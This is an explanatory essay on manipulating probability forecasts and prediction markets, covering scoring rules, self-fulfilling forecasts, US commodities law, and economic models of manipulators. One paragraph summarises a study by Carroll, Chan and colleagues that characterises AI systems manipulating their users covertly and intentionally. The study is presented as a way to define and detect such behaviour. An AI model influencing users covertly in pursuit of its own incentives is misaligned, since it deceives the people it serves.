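# Manipulating a forecast: what counts, what it costs and how it can be detected when forecasts affect events

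## How forecasts are scored, traded and read

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a future event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 30% chance that a bank closes before the end of the year. Weather services, economists, forecasting platforms and betting markets publish these forecasts, and farmers, depositors, investors and officials act on them, so some people want a number other than the honest one. A person may report a probability she does not believe, trade in a market only to move its price, bring about or prevent the event, or tamper with the record that decides whether it happened. A forecast can also change its event unintentionally, because readers respond to it. Writers on the subject disagree about which of these count as manipulation, and their disagreement depends on how forecasters revise their beliefs, what they earn for a good forecast,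 and how their forecasts reach readers.

### Honest changes of mind

Most changes in a forecast come from new evidence, not manipulation. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain for the next day, and knows from old records that the barometer falls the evening before 70% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. In 100 such evenings, the barometer would fall before 35 wet days and 15 dry ones, so if it falls, her probability of rain should rise to 35 out of 50, or 70%. The same calculation gives 30% if the barometer doesn't fall. This is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of an event by how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not.

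Strong evidence should move a forecast a lot, so a large or sudden jump is not a sign of manipulation. An honest forecast also has no predictable drift. Before checking the barometer, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50% might expect to end at either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. Those average to 50%. If she expected to end higher on average, she should already have raised her forecast. Only evidence that bears on the event can justify a change, so a bribe, a bet elsewhere or a wish for a headline may explain why someone changed a forecast but can't justify it.

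### Why honesty can pay

Someone who buys forecasts cannot see what the forecaster believes, so the payment has to give her a reason to report it honestly. A scoring rule sets that payment based on the forecast and the outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of a natural rule that fails, which pays the forecaster *p* if it rains and 1 − *p* if it does not, where *p* is the probability of rain she reports. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects 0.58 if she reports 70% and 0.70 if she reports 100%, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

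A *proper* scoring rule removes that temptation: a forecaster who reports her real belief earns the highest expected score. If any other report earns strictly less, the rule is *strictly* proper. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and his answer of 1950 was a quadratic one. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open still uses it, while Metaculus, another such platform, uses a logarithmic rule. The quadratic score can take this form:

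$$S(p,i) = 2p_i - \|p\|^2$$

Here *p* is the forecaster's full list of probabilities, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, and ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squares of her probabilities. The first term raises her score as *p<sub>i</sub>* increases. The second lowers her score as she concentrates probability on one outcome, by enough that exaggerating her beliefs reduces her expected score. For the forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance, the possible reports compare as follows.

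| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

In general, a forecaster with belief *q* who reports *p* has an expected score of ‖*q*‖² − ‖*p* − *q*‖². She controls only the second term, which is zero when she reports *q*. For a yes-or-no event, a false report lowers the expected score by twice the square of the error, so small lies lose little. Shading the report by 5 percentage points lowers the expected score by 0.005, while shading it by 20 points lowers it by 0.08, sixteen times as much.

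Many authors write the same rule as a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through a forecast of 0.6, for which an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The same calculation gives an expected penalty of only 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.9. Forecasters therefore expect smaller penalties on near-certain events, which is harmless as long as they cannot make an event near-certain themselves.

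That proviso is one of the conditions the guarantee depends on. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that earlier work on scoring rules assumed that a prediction does not influence the event. The calculation above makes the same assumption, since *q* stays fixed while *p* varies. The forecaster must also value each extra point of score equally, a condition that *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states explicitly. A contestant who cares only about finishing first in a tournament does not, and may prefer a bold report to an honest one. Finally, the score must be her only stake in the forecast. If a client will pay her more than 0.08 to say 90% when she believes 70%, the payment exceeds the score she expects to lose by misreporting.

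### Contracts, order books and market makers

A prediction market derives probabilities from trading. The basic contract, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) call "winner-take-all" in *Prediction Markets*, pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. At a price of 30 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 35% expects to gain 5 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 25% expects to gain 5 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and readers treat the resulting price as a probability. This probability is approximate because fees, the money that a position ties up, and traders who buy as insurance can all move the price away from what anyone believes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also warn against treating a market as a single person with a single set of expectations.

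Many exchanges use an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. For example, the best offer to buy the bank contract might be 28 cents, while sellers offer 200 contracts at 31 cents, 300 at 33 and 1,000 at 40. A trader who wants 600 contracts at once buys the first two lots and 100 contracts from the third, for a total of 201 dollars. The last trade price is now 40 cents, but the midpoint between the best remaining offers has moved much less, from 29.5 to 34 cents, so the price the public sees depends on which figure the exchange displays. Both figures can change this way without anyone changing their mind about the bank. How long the new price lasts depends on whether other traders make new offers to sell.

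When few people trade, an order book may be almost empty. An automated market maker is a program that keeps trading possible by always quoting a price, which it moves by a fixed formula as people trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes one based on a scoring rule. Participants announce probabilities in turn, and each receives the score of her own announcement minus the score of the one before. With the quadratic rule above and a starting quote of 50%, a trader who moves the quote to 70% wins 0.32 if it rains and loses 0.48 if it stays dry, so if she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she expects to gain 0.08. If the next trader shares that belief but moves the quote to 90%, he expects to lose 0.08, and whoever moves it back can expect to gain the same amount. The scores in between cancel, so the sponsor pays only the last score minus the score of the starting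 quote. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) therefore claims that a group's estimate costs no more than an individual's.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that much of the theory behind this design assumes traders consider only the current trade. A trader who plans to return may gain by misleading the others first and trading against them afterwards. The design's liquidity, the amount of trading that the market absorbs for a given change in price, also does not grow as more people trade. A manipulator therefore needs as much money to push Hanson's quote a given distance in a popular market as in a neglected one, although a popular market has more people ready to push it back.

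### From evidence to payoff

Scores and contracts both pay out at the far end of a chain:

evidence → report or price → readers' response → event → measured outcome → payoff

For the bank, the evidence is its accounts and the news about its loans. Forecasters and traders use this evidence to estimate the probability that the bank will close. Depositors read the estimate and decide whether to withdraw their money. The bank then closes or survives, a regulator publishes a notice, and the contract pays according to the notice. The payout may not match what happened to the bank, even if everyone involved is honest. If the bank closes on 30 December but the notice is dated 2 January, a contract that relies on the notice's date will pay as if the bank had survived the year.

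Someone who wants to distort the result can interfere at four places.

- The report or price. A forecaster can state a probability she does not hold. A trader can buy in order to move the price and not because the purchase should pay at the true probability, which is price manipulation.
- The readers' response. Someone can circulate a price of 40 cents as proof that the bank is finished, and leave out that a single order of 201 dollars produced it.
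- The event. A large depositor who holds contracts on the bank's closure can withdraw his money and help to bring the closure about. This is event manipulation.
- The settlement. Someone with a stake can press an official to put an earlier date on the notice, or sway a vote on how to read the contract's terms. This is settlement manipulation.

An employee who sees unpublished losses in the bank's books and buys contracts on its closure is trading on information and does none of these things. Her trades make the price more accurate, though they may well be illegal.

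Interference at one link can also affect later links. A false price may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which may close the bank. The contract then pays on an accurate record of a real closure, and the person who pushed the price up can profit from it.

### When readers change the event

To describe what publication does, Oesterheld and colleagues use a response function, *f*(*p*): the probability the event has once a forecaster has published *p*. (In their model, strictly, it is the probability that a well-informed forecaster would then assign.) For rain the function is flat, because the sky is the same whatever the forecast. For a bank it is not. In their illustration a newspaper publishes the chance *p* of a bank run, its readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and

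$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{9}{10}\right)$$

If the newspaper publishes 30%, the chance of a run becomes about 25%; if it publishes 70%, the chance becomes about 72%. Across all possible forecasts, the chance ranges from 8% to 95%, and three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) would be exactly right after publication. The curve is illustrative and was not estimated from real banks. It shows why the phrase "the true probability" needs care, because this bank has no single probability of a run that is independent of what the newspaper publishes.

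In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) defined such a prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His invented example was a solvent bank in 1932 that became insolvent because depositors believed a rumour that it already was. A self-defeating prophecy, which he called "suicidal", changes behaviour so that the prediction fails. For example, a forecast of a traffic jam can prevent the jam if it leads enough drivers to take another road.

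The response function *f* rises with *p* when a forecast tends to fulfil itself and falls when it tends to defeat itself. Merton required the original belief in a self-fulfilling prophecy to be false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, found this too strict, because in some cases it is hard to say what the facts were before anyone acted on the belief. He asked instead whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He also argued that the people involved usually misread what happened. Banks do sometimes fail because they are insolvent, so depositors who have just ruined a sound bank will naturally conclude that they were right to worry. Merton had already noted that whoever predicted the failure can cite it as proof of foresight.

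A forecast's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that nobody manipulated it. Three questions remain. The first is which kinds of interference do harm, since a false price may fool nobody and an honest forecast may start a bank run. The second is when a forecaster can avoid changing the probability of an event at all, since depositors, for example, may interpret silence too. The third is what an observer who sees only prices, trades and outcomes can learn about why a forecast moved, since a trader can place the same order for 600 contracts with or without secret knowledge.

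## Defining manipulation by intent or by harm

Suppose two people each buy 600 contracts on a bank's closure and push the price to 40 cents. One has studied the bank's accounts and expects it to fail, while the other wants to frighten its depositors. Most people would call only the second buyer a manipulator, even though the orders are identical. On the intent view, he is one because he trades to mislead. On the harm view, manipulation depends on how a trade or report affects prices, other traders and the people who read the forecast. A liar who succeeds is usually a manipulator on both views. The views differ on liars who fail, honest people who cause damage, and traders who mislead others without making anything worse.

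### Intent as the mark of manipulation

Defining manipulation by intent separates lies from mistakes. If one forecaster honestly but wrongly puts the chance of rain at 90% and another reports 90% for a bribe, only the second has done anything wrong, even though both publish the same number. The definition also covers failed attempts, because someone who tries to start a bank run with a false price has behaved just as badly if depositors don't see it.

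Daniel Fischel and David Ross (1991), in *Should the Law Prohibit Manipulation in Financial Markets?*, argued that only intent can distinguish manipulation from ordinary trading, because no objective feature of a trade does. Ordinary trading also fits earlier definitions of manipulation as interfering with supply and demand, inducing others to trade, or forcing a price to an artificial level. A large purchase is itself part of demand, any visible order may lead other people to trade, and nobody can call a price artificial without knowing the right one. Fischel and Ross therefore defined a trade as manipulative when the trader means to move the price in some direction, does not believe it would move that way without the trade, and profits only from the power to move it, not from information.

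An outsider cannot observe any of these directly. In 2024, for example, commentators suspected that a French trader's large purchases of Trump contracts were part of an influence campaign, but he seems to have been trying to make a profit. Fischel and Ross concluded that the law should not prohibit genuine trades, whatever the trader intended, because a prohibition would also deter honest trades. They would have left false statements and fictitious trades to fraud law.

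They also thought that manipulation by trading would mostly defeat itself, because a trader who buys heavily raises the price he pays and then lowers the price he receives when he sells. That argument assumes he wants a trading profit, but people who manipulate forecasts often want something else. A campaign that buys its own candidate's contracts to look strong on television can hold them until the election and treat the loss as an advertising expense.

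### What US law requires

U.S. commodities law, which governs the country's regulated prediction markets, defines manipulation by both intent and effect. Under the traditional test, the authorities must show that the accused was able to move the price, that an artificial price existed, that the accused caused it, and that he specifically intended to cause it. An artificial price is one that does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand, a phrase Fischel and Ross thought empty.

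The outcome of *CFTC v. Wilson* depended on that phrase. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts, accused traders of structuring their bids to affect the settlement price of an interest-rate contract. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the court agreed that the bids had moved the price in favour of positions the traders already held. It still rejected the manipulation claim, because the traders had a legitimate economic reason for their bids and the CFTC had no evidence that the resulting price was artificial. Intent to affect the price was not enough to establish manipulation, and it could not be used to prove that the price was artificial.

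This makes the test hard to meet. Beville and Rahill (2025), in *3 Rulings Show Hurdles To Proving Market Manipulation Fraud*, find it hardest where the price effect was short-lived and where the accused only traded, without making any false statement. Attempts to push a prediction market's price often have both features. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created another route to liability by adding a fraud provision to the statute (*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, 2021). Under the CFTC's rule based on that provision, a person can be liable for using a manipulative or deceptive device recklessly as well as intentionally. The rule is more useful against someone who spreads a false story about a price than against someone who only buys.

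The statute also regulates the contracts themselves. An exchange may list only those that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it must monitor trading to prevent manipulation and price distortion. The listing rule applies before anyone has traded, so it doesn't depend on any trader's intent. The exchange makes most of these judgements itself, since it can list a new contract one business day after certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies. According to the CFTC's advance notice of proposed rulemaking on prediction markets (March 2026), exchanges listed about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025.

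CFTC staff reminded exchanges of the duty on 12 March 2026 in Staff Advisory 26-08. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reported that the staff wanted exchanges to consult regulators before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation or insider trading. The advisory creates no new obligations but suggests extra steps for certain kinds of contract, according to Mondaq's *CFTC issues parallel actions on prediction markets*. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, saw the advisory and the advance notice together as a sign that the CFTC intends to be the only regulator of these markets, despite legal challenges from states such as Nevada and Arizona.

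The CFTC withdrew an earlier proposal on event contracts in February. In June it published *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal on when a contract is contrary to the public interest, and it approved the final version on 4 December. According to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026), the rule will limit contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, and takes effect after 60 days. The CFTC defines gaming as the game itself, not as betting on something, and Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges, expects this definition to help it against the states.

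Three other measures came in the same autumn. In October the CFTC proposed writing its authority over sports, politics and culture contracts into its rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. In November it finalised the data that markets must report on certain event contracts, as CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts* reports. On 3 December it proposed standards for advertising and for handling customers' money. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) says these are open to comment for 60 days. The three measures concern which contracts exchanges may list, who oversees them and how companies sell them. As reported, none replaces the four-part test for a trader accused of manipulation.

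### Harm as the mark of manipulation

People who prefer to define manipulation by its effects think looking for intent is a mistake. CAIA, an association of investment professionals, summarises three objections to an intent test by the legal scholar Gina-Gail Fletcher. The first is that sophisticated traders can always give an innocent explanation afterwards. The second is that the test also catches failed attempts that hurt nobody, so enforcing it wastes money and disturbs a working market. The third is that if a strategy is sure to lose, the law should let it lose. Defenders of an intent test can answer the second objection by saying that punishing failed attempts deters people from trying, as criminal law does with attempted theft. US commodities law does prohibit attempted manipulation.

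The most precise definition based mainly on harm is in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, by the finance professors Kyle and Viswanathan (2008). They would prohibit a trading strategy only if the trader intends a scheme that makes prices less accurate as signals for where resources should go and also makes the market less liquid, so that people who want to pass on a risk find it harder to trade. This definition still requires intent, but a trader who means to mislead others would not violate it unless the scheme would do both kinds of damage.

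They require a trade to reduce both accuracy and liquidity because ordinary trading often reduces one of them. Suppose an analyst works out from public accounts that the bank is weak, and buys contracts on its closure. Her purchase makes the price more accurate but the market less liquid, because other traders lose money to people like her and protect themselves by offering worse prices. Now suppose a depositor buys the same contracts as insurance. He has no special information and may push the price too high, but liquidity improves because others can trade with him without fearing that he knows more than they do. A law against reducing liquidity would prohibit the analyst's trade, and a law against making prices less accurate would prohibit the depositor's.

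Kyle and Viswanathan (2009), in the slides of a talk also called *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, apply the definition to particular schemes. One is a squeeze, in which a trader gains control of so much of a commodity that people who have promised to deliver it must buy from him at his price. Their example is the Hunt brothers' silver squeeze of 1979–80. A squeeze does both of the harms in the definition, because the high price gives producers and users a false signal of scarcity and the fear of being squeezed makes the market less liquid. It requires no lie, just as the oil exporters' cartel OPEC operates in public without deceiving anyone, and this is one of their reasons for rejecting deceit as the definition.

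They also distinguish accuracy from good forecasting. In a squeezed market, the price can be an excellent forecast of the distortion a manipulator is causing, because traders may put exactly the right probability on the squeeze at every moment. People responding to that price will still send silver to the wrong places.

Kyle and Viswanathan present this as a return to traditional law, and they use their two kinds of damage to define an artificial price and specific intent in the four-part test. An artificial price is an inaccurate price in a market whose liquidity has suffered, and specific intent is the intent to cause both the inaccuracy and the loss of liquidity. This gives "artificial" a meaning that Fischel and Ross said it lacked. Kyle and Viswanathan say that investigators can recognise a squeeze because the manipulator finances his holdings outside the ordinary lending market. But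 they admit that investigators would struggle to tell a dishonest chief executive who talks up his company's shares from one who is merely too optimistic, or a predatory short-seller from one who is protecting buyers from an inflated price.

### Who gets hurt

Kyle and Viswanathan wrote about financial and commodity markets, where manipulation mainly harms traders and people who rely on prices to allocate resources. A forecast can also harm people in other ways.

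Manipulation can take money from other traders. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a contract on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, that paid according to whether Bitcoin rose over five minutes. Traders who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin in the last seconds to tip the result. Over two months, in the five-minute periods they classed as manipulated, 821 accounts made $8.2 million and retail traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues picked out the 821 accounts by their profits in those periods, so the figures show who gained but cannot prove what any one of them intended. A loss is not enough to show manipulation either, because well-informed traders take money from badly informed ones every day.

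A second harm is giving readers false beliefs, which can happen without any trade. In 2026 a 21-year-old published invented election polls under the name of a company that did not exist. According to Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, several news organisations reported the figures as real, and the mayor of Los Angeles shared one that put her ahead. Two people who knew about his Kalshi account said he had placed no bets on those races. Kalshi claimed its prices barely moved, though it has an interest in saying so. If that is right, most of the people he misled were newspaper readers rather than traders.

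False beliefs can in turn change events. Kyle and Viswanathan describe a model by Goldstein and Guembel (2006) in which a trader bets heavily against the shares of a sound company that needs to raise money. The share price falls, investors take the fall as bad news and refuse to finance the company, and it fails. The trader makes a profit without saying anything false, and the company's failure makes the low price look correct.

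The last harm is lost trust. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on television coverage of prediction markets, argues that accusations of manipulation may do more damage than manipulation itself. When Charles Evans Hughes led Woodrow Wilson in the New York betting market in 1916, Democrats called the market rigged and newspapers reported the charge. The fake polls of 2026 raised similar suspicions, though apparently no trading scheme was behind them. Because people can lose trust in a market that nobody has manipulated, lost trust is a reason to prevent manipulation but a poor way to identify it.

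### Where the criteria come apart

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* about software that influences its users, but their criteria also apply to forecasts. They found that definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria: whether the manipulator has an incentive to change someone, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether anyone is harmed. Their own definition uses only the first three, so a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", an observer can judge from behaviour without settling what, if anything, the system intends.

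Any one of the four can be present without the others. A weather forecaster who has bet on rain has an incentive to exaggerate but may still report honestly. A candidate who announces that she is buying her own contracts to raise their price acts intentionally but not covertly. A trader who hides a large order by splitting it into small ones acts covertly but may do no harm. The table compares the two definitions on five cases. Its middle columns show whether each case meets a plain intent test and which, if any, of Kyle and Viswanathan's two kinds of damage it causes.

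| Case | Did someone trade or report in order to mislead? | Does it damage both price accuracy and liquidity? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party urges its members to buy its contracts so that newspaper readers will think it popular | The party did; a member who expects success may not have | Accuracy probably falls, but liquidity probably rises | False beliefs, perhaps changed votes |
| A trader with good information sells a little to hide it, then buys a lot | Yes | No: accuracy falls briefly and then improves | Other traders lose money |
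| A warning of a dam failure leads to repairs that prevent it | No, unless the forecaster exaggerated | There is no trade to judge | Lives saved; perhaps less trust in the next warning |
| An honest forecast starts a bank run | No | There is no trade to judge | The bank fails and its owners and depositors lose money |
| A man bets that he will miss an event, then stays at home | No: his bet points towards what will happen | Liquidity falls, but the price becomes a better forecast | Other traders lose money; the event changes |

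The party in the table is the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a small German liberal party. Before Berlin's state election of 1999, the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* printed daily prices from a market in the parties' vote shares. The FDP stood at 4.23%, a little below the 5% that a party generally needs to enter the Berlin parliament. *When Predictions Become News* quotes an email in which the local party headquarters told members that many citizens took these prices for poll results. The party therefore wanted its price to rise in the final days and asked members to buy. The FDP won 2.2% of the vote, so a higher price would have made the forecast less accurate.

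On the intent view, the party was plainly trying to manipulate the forecast. The members are harder to judge, because the email closed by saying that "we are all convinced of the success of our party", and a member who believed that had an honest reason to buy. Defenders of the view can reply that the organiser's intention is the one that matters. Fischel and Ross's narrower definition doesn't cover even the party, which wanted votes rather than a trading profit. They would also have had to permit the members' trades, because those trades were real.

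Kyle and Viswanathan's definition fits this case less well. Party members who buy out of loyalty are the kind of uninformed traders who make a market more liquid, because better-informed people can profit by selling to them. If the plan made the price less accurate but the market more liquid, it was not manipulation under their definition, even though it was an unusually clear written plan to distort a published forecast.

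The Bitcoin contracts raise the same problem with more money at stake. Dai and colleagues found that the pushes made the Bitcoin price less informative but the Bitcoin market more liquid. Dealers knew that a late order might come from someone who was only trying to change the contract's outcome, so they had less reason to fear that the buyer knew something they didn't. Kyle and Viswanathan could reply that some practices should be illegal without counting as manipulation, since their list of such practices includes some ways of faking a price to influence a contract that settles on it. A defender could add that people who bought the five-minute contracts got worse than fair odds, so the market for those contracts got worse even as the Bitcoin market improved. Neither reply accounts for the harm to the Berlin newspaper's readers, who were not trading. To include them, the harm view needs a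 wider list of victims than Kyle and Viswanathan's.

Traders who mislead others to hide what they know are a hard case for the intent view. Suppose a trader thinks the bank has an 80% chance of closing while the price is about 30 cents. She first sells 100 contracts at 28 cents, on which she expects to lose 52 dollars. If the sale persuades others that the bank is safe, and she can then buy 1,000 contracts at an average of 33 cents instead of 40, she saves 70 dollars and comes out 18 dollars ahead. She meant the sale to mislead. Kyle and Viswanathan call this bluffing and consider it benign, since it may slightly increase liquidity for others and the extra profit encourages people to gather information. Fischel and Ross would not condemn her either, because her profit comes from what she knows. Anyone who condemns all trades made to mislead has to condemn hers, but can reply that newspaper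 readers who saw the price after her first sale were misled about the bank, whatever she did later.

Whether a warning is a difficult case depends on what the forecaster believed. An engineer may think that a dam has a 70% chance of failing if nobody repairs it. If she publishes that figure with its condition and the repairs follow, she has misled no one. But if she believed 30% and published 70% because a lower figure would not have moved the authorities to act, then on the intent view she manipulated the forecast, even if she saved a town. Some holders of this view accept that conclusion and say that a manipulation can be justified, as a lie can. On the harm view she did not manipulate the forecast. This may be too lenient, since it seems to permit any exaggeration that turns out well. Holders of the harm view can answer that the harm comes later, when people who remember a disaster that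 never happened ignore the next warning.

The bank run reverses these positions. If causing harm were enough to make someone a manipulator, a newspaper whose honest forecast started a run would be one, which few people would accept. That is a good reason for Kyle and Viswanathan to keep intent in their definition. Under the intent view, the newspaper is not a manipulator, but neither is an editor who knew that the story would ruin a sound bank and printed it anyway to sell copies. People who hold this view would call him reckless, a different fault that may be just as serious.

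A person who bets on his own conduct escapes both definitions as people usually state them. George Santos, a former congressman, reportedly bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. Someone who makes such a bet and then stays at home has told no lie, and his bet moves the price towards what happens. Kyle and Viswanathan's definition could still cover him if "accuracy" has the meaning they give it. The price correctly forecasts an absence that the bet itself may have caused, so it gives nobody useful information, and people who suspect that such a bettor is in the market will not want to trade there.

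US law takes a simpler approach and judges the contract rather than the person. If one person can decide the outcome without giving anything up, the contract is readily susceptible to manipulation, whether or not he bets on it. The statute also gives the CFTC public-interest power over a class of contracts that includes those on occurrences "beyond the control of the parties", but a man can control whether he attends a speech.

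## The view that markets correct false prices

A false price does harm only if it lasts long enough for someone to act on it, and other traders have a reason to correct it before then. Suppose the bank's accounts justify a 30% chance of closure, but a manipulator has pushed the contract's price up to 40 cents by buying. A trader who has read the accounts can sell at 40 cents and expect to gain 10 cents per contract at the manipulator's expense, and these sales push the price back down.

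The economist Robin Hanson, who designed the scoring-rule market described earlier, goes further, arguing that manipulators usually make prices more accurate. The writer Matthew Yglesias had objected that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if a misleading price weakened support for clean-energy laws. Hanson replied in *Rah Price Manipulators* that these companies would improve the market, because people who expected to win their money would trade more and study the subject harder.

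### How a manipulator can improve the price

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, based a formal version of this argument on a model that Albert Kyle, whose definition of manipulation appeared above, published in 1985. Kyle's model has three kinds of participant. Informed traders know what a contract is worth, which for the bank means the probability that a careful reader of its accounts would give. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Dealers see the total of all orders but not who sent them, and set the price at their best estimate of the contract's worth:

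$$p = p_0 + \lambda\,(y - \bar y)$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the price before trading, *y* is the net number of contracts that people buy, and *ȳ* is the number the dealers expected. Unexpected buying may reflect good information or only noise, so the dealers raise the price by a limited amount, λ, for each unexpected contract.

Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator who cares about the price as well as his profit. He has a target price *t*, and his loss grows with the square of the miss, so missing by 20 cents is four times as bad as missing by 10. The other traders know only the average of his possible targets, *t̄*, and how widely they might vary.

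A simplified version shows what follows. Suppose the manipulator knows nothing special about the bank and maximises his trading profit minus *k*(*p* − *t*)², where *k* measures how much he cares about the target. His best order is

$$m = 2k(\bar t - p_0) + \frac{k}{1+k\lambda}\,(t - \bar t)$$

The dealers can work out the first term because it depends only on the average target. They include it in *ȳ*, so it has no effect on the price. The manipulator still has to buy that many contracts, because the dealers would treat missing orders as bad news and lower the price. Only the second term surprises the dealers, and it averages zero across all the targets he might have had.

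An individual manipulator can still move a price. Suppose the price starts at 30 cents, the dealers expect a target of 60 cents, and *kλ* equals 1. A manipulator who wants 60 cents does not move the price, while one who wants 80 cents raises it by 10 cents. Hanson similarly writes in his post that a purchase raises the price if everyone else's actions are held fixed, but that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average.

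The gain in accuracy comes from the manipulator's surprises, which act as extra noise. Noise lets informed traders hide their orders, and they win money from the people who cause it. If *N* traders all know the contract's worth, Kyle's model gives each of them an expected profit of

$$\frac{\sigma s}{\sqrt{N}\,(N+1)}$$

where *σ* is the dealers' uncertainty about the contract's worth and *s* is the typical size of the noise in the orders, both measured as standard deviations. After trading, the variance of the price's error is *σ*²/(*N* + 1).

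Suppose *σ* is 20 cents, *s* is 100 contracts, and studying the bank's accounts costs 5 dollars. One informed trader would earn 10 dollars before that cost, but two would earn only 4.71 dollars each, so only one person studies the accounts. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the noise to 200 contracts, three people study them, because three informed traders would earn 5.77 dollars each and four would earn only 4. The typical error in the price then falls from about 14 cents to 10.

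The formula for the error does not contain *s*. If the number of informed traders stays the same, they respond to more noise by placing larger orders, and the price is exactly as accurate as before. More noise therefore improves accuracy only if it leads more people to do research.

### What the argument assumes

For the market to correct a false price, the other traders must know that manipulation is possible and roughly what manipulators want. If the dealers in the example had not expected a manipulator, the one with the 80-cent target would have raised the price by 25 cents instead of 10. A newly listed contract may attract someone whose interest in the price nobody has noticed, and the dealers would then not allow for that person's manipulation.

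Informed traders also need enough money. In the example, if the contract is worth 20 cents less than its starting price, a single informed trader sells 100 contracts when the noise is low. When the noise doubles, the three informed traders sell about 346 in total. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version of the argument, assumed that traders care only about expected profit, not risk. Real traders may hesitate to put most of their savings into a bet that is favourable but not certain to win.

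In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with rich, biased traders, or "whales", who moved prices in proportion to their share of the market's capital. The distortion was temporary, but it was larger and lasted longer when other bettors learned slowly or copied recent trades. Hanson and Oprea rely on other traders to profit by betting against the error, but traders who copy a whale add to it.

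Finally, people must be able to learn more by working harder, and they must be willing to do so for higher profits. A model by Siemroth supports part of this. In it, traders with more money at stake are more willing to pay for information, and giving all traders more money usually reduces the bias in the price. But if only the bank's directors know about its losses, outsiders can't find them in the public accounts, however much they would profit.

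Some evidence suggests that real prediction markets resemble Kyle's model. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) used a method based on the model to identify traders whose orders added information to the price, and found that the other traders' combined effect looked like noise. This supports the model's description of who trades, but the paper does not test whether manipulators attract more informed traders, which Hanson's conclusion requires. Hanson calls his result a reasonable presumption, not "an absolute guarantee".

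### Imitating the strongest evidence

In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham (2014) thought Hanson and Oprea had assumed too much by letting every trader know the average and spread of the manipulator's targets. They also noted that the result concerns average accuracy and does not apply to Hanson's scoring-rule design, in which traders announce probabilities in turn. They studied that design with two traders who each move once. One may be a manipulator, who wants the final probability to be as high as possible and does not care how much money they lose. Their example of a manipulator is an assistant professor awaiting a tenure decision who trades in a market on how often other researchers will cite her paper.

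A manipulator who moves last can set the probability as high as he likes. If he moves first, the result depends on what the other trader suspects. If she knows he is a manipulator, she ignores him. If she suspects nothing, he pretends to have the strongest evidence an honest trader could have, and she believes him. If she is unsure, he may give himself away by always claiming the strongest evidence.

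For example, suppose the starting probability is 50%, the second trader has no evidence, and there is a 20% chance that the first trader is a manipulator. An honest first trader has evidence that supports a probability of 90% one time in twenty and 80% one time in five. The rest of the time, the evidence points below 50%. If manipulators always announced 90%, then in 100 such markets 20 manipulators and only 4 honest traders would announce it, so the second trader would discount the announcement and settle on about 57%. A manipulator would do better to announce 80%, which the second trader would still believe.

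In equilibrium, the manipulator announces 90% three times in ten and 80% the other seven. The second trader moves to 66% after either announcement, so the manipulator cannot gain by changing how often he makes each one. Huang and Shoham prove that in general the manipulator randomly chooses which of the traders with the strongest signals to imitate, and announces only numbers that an honest trader might.

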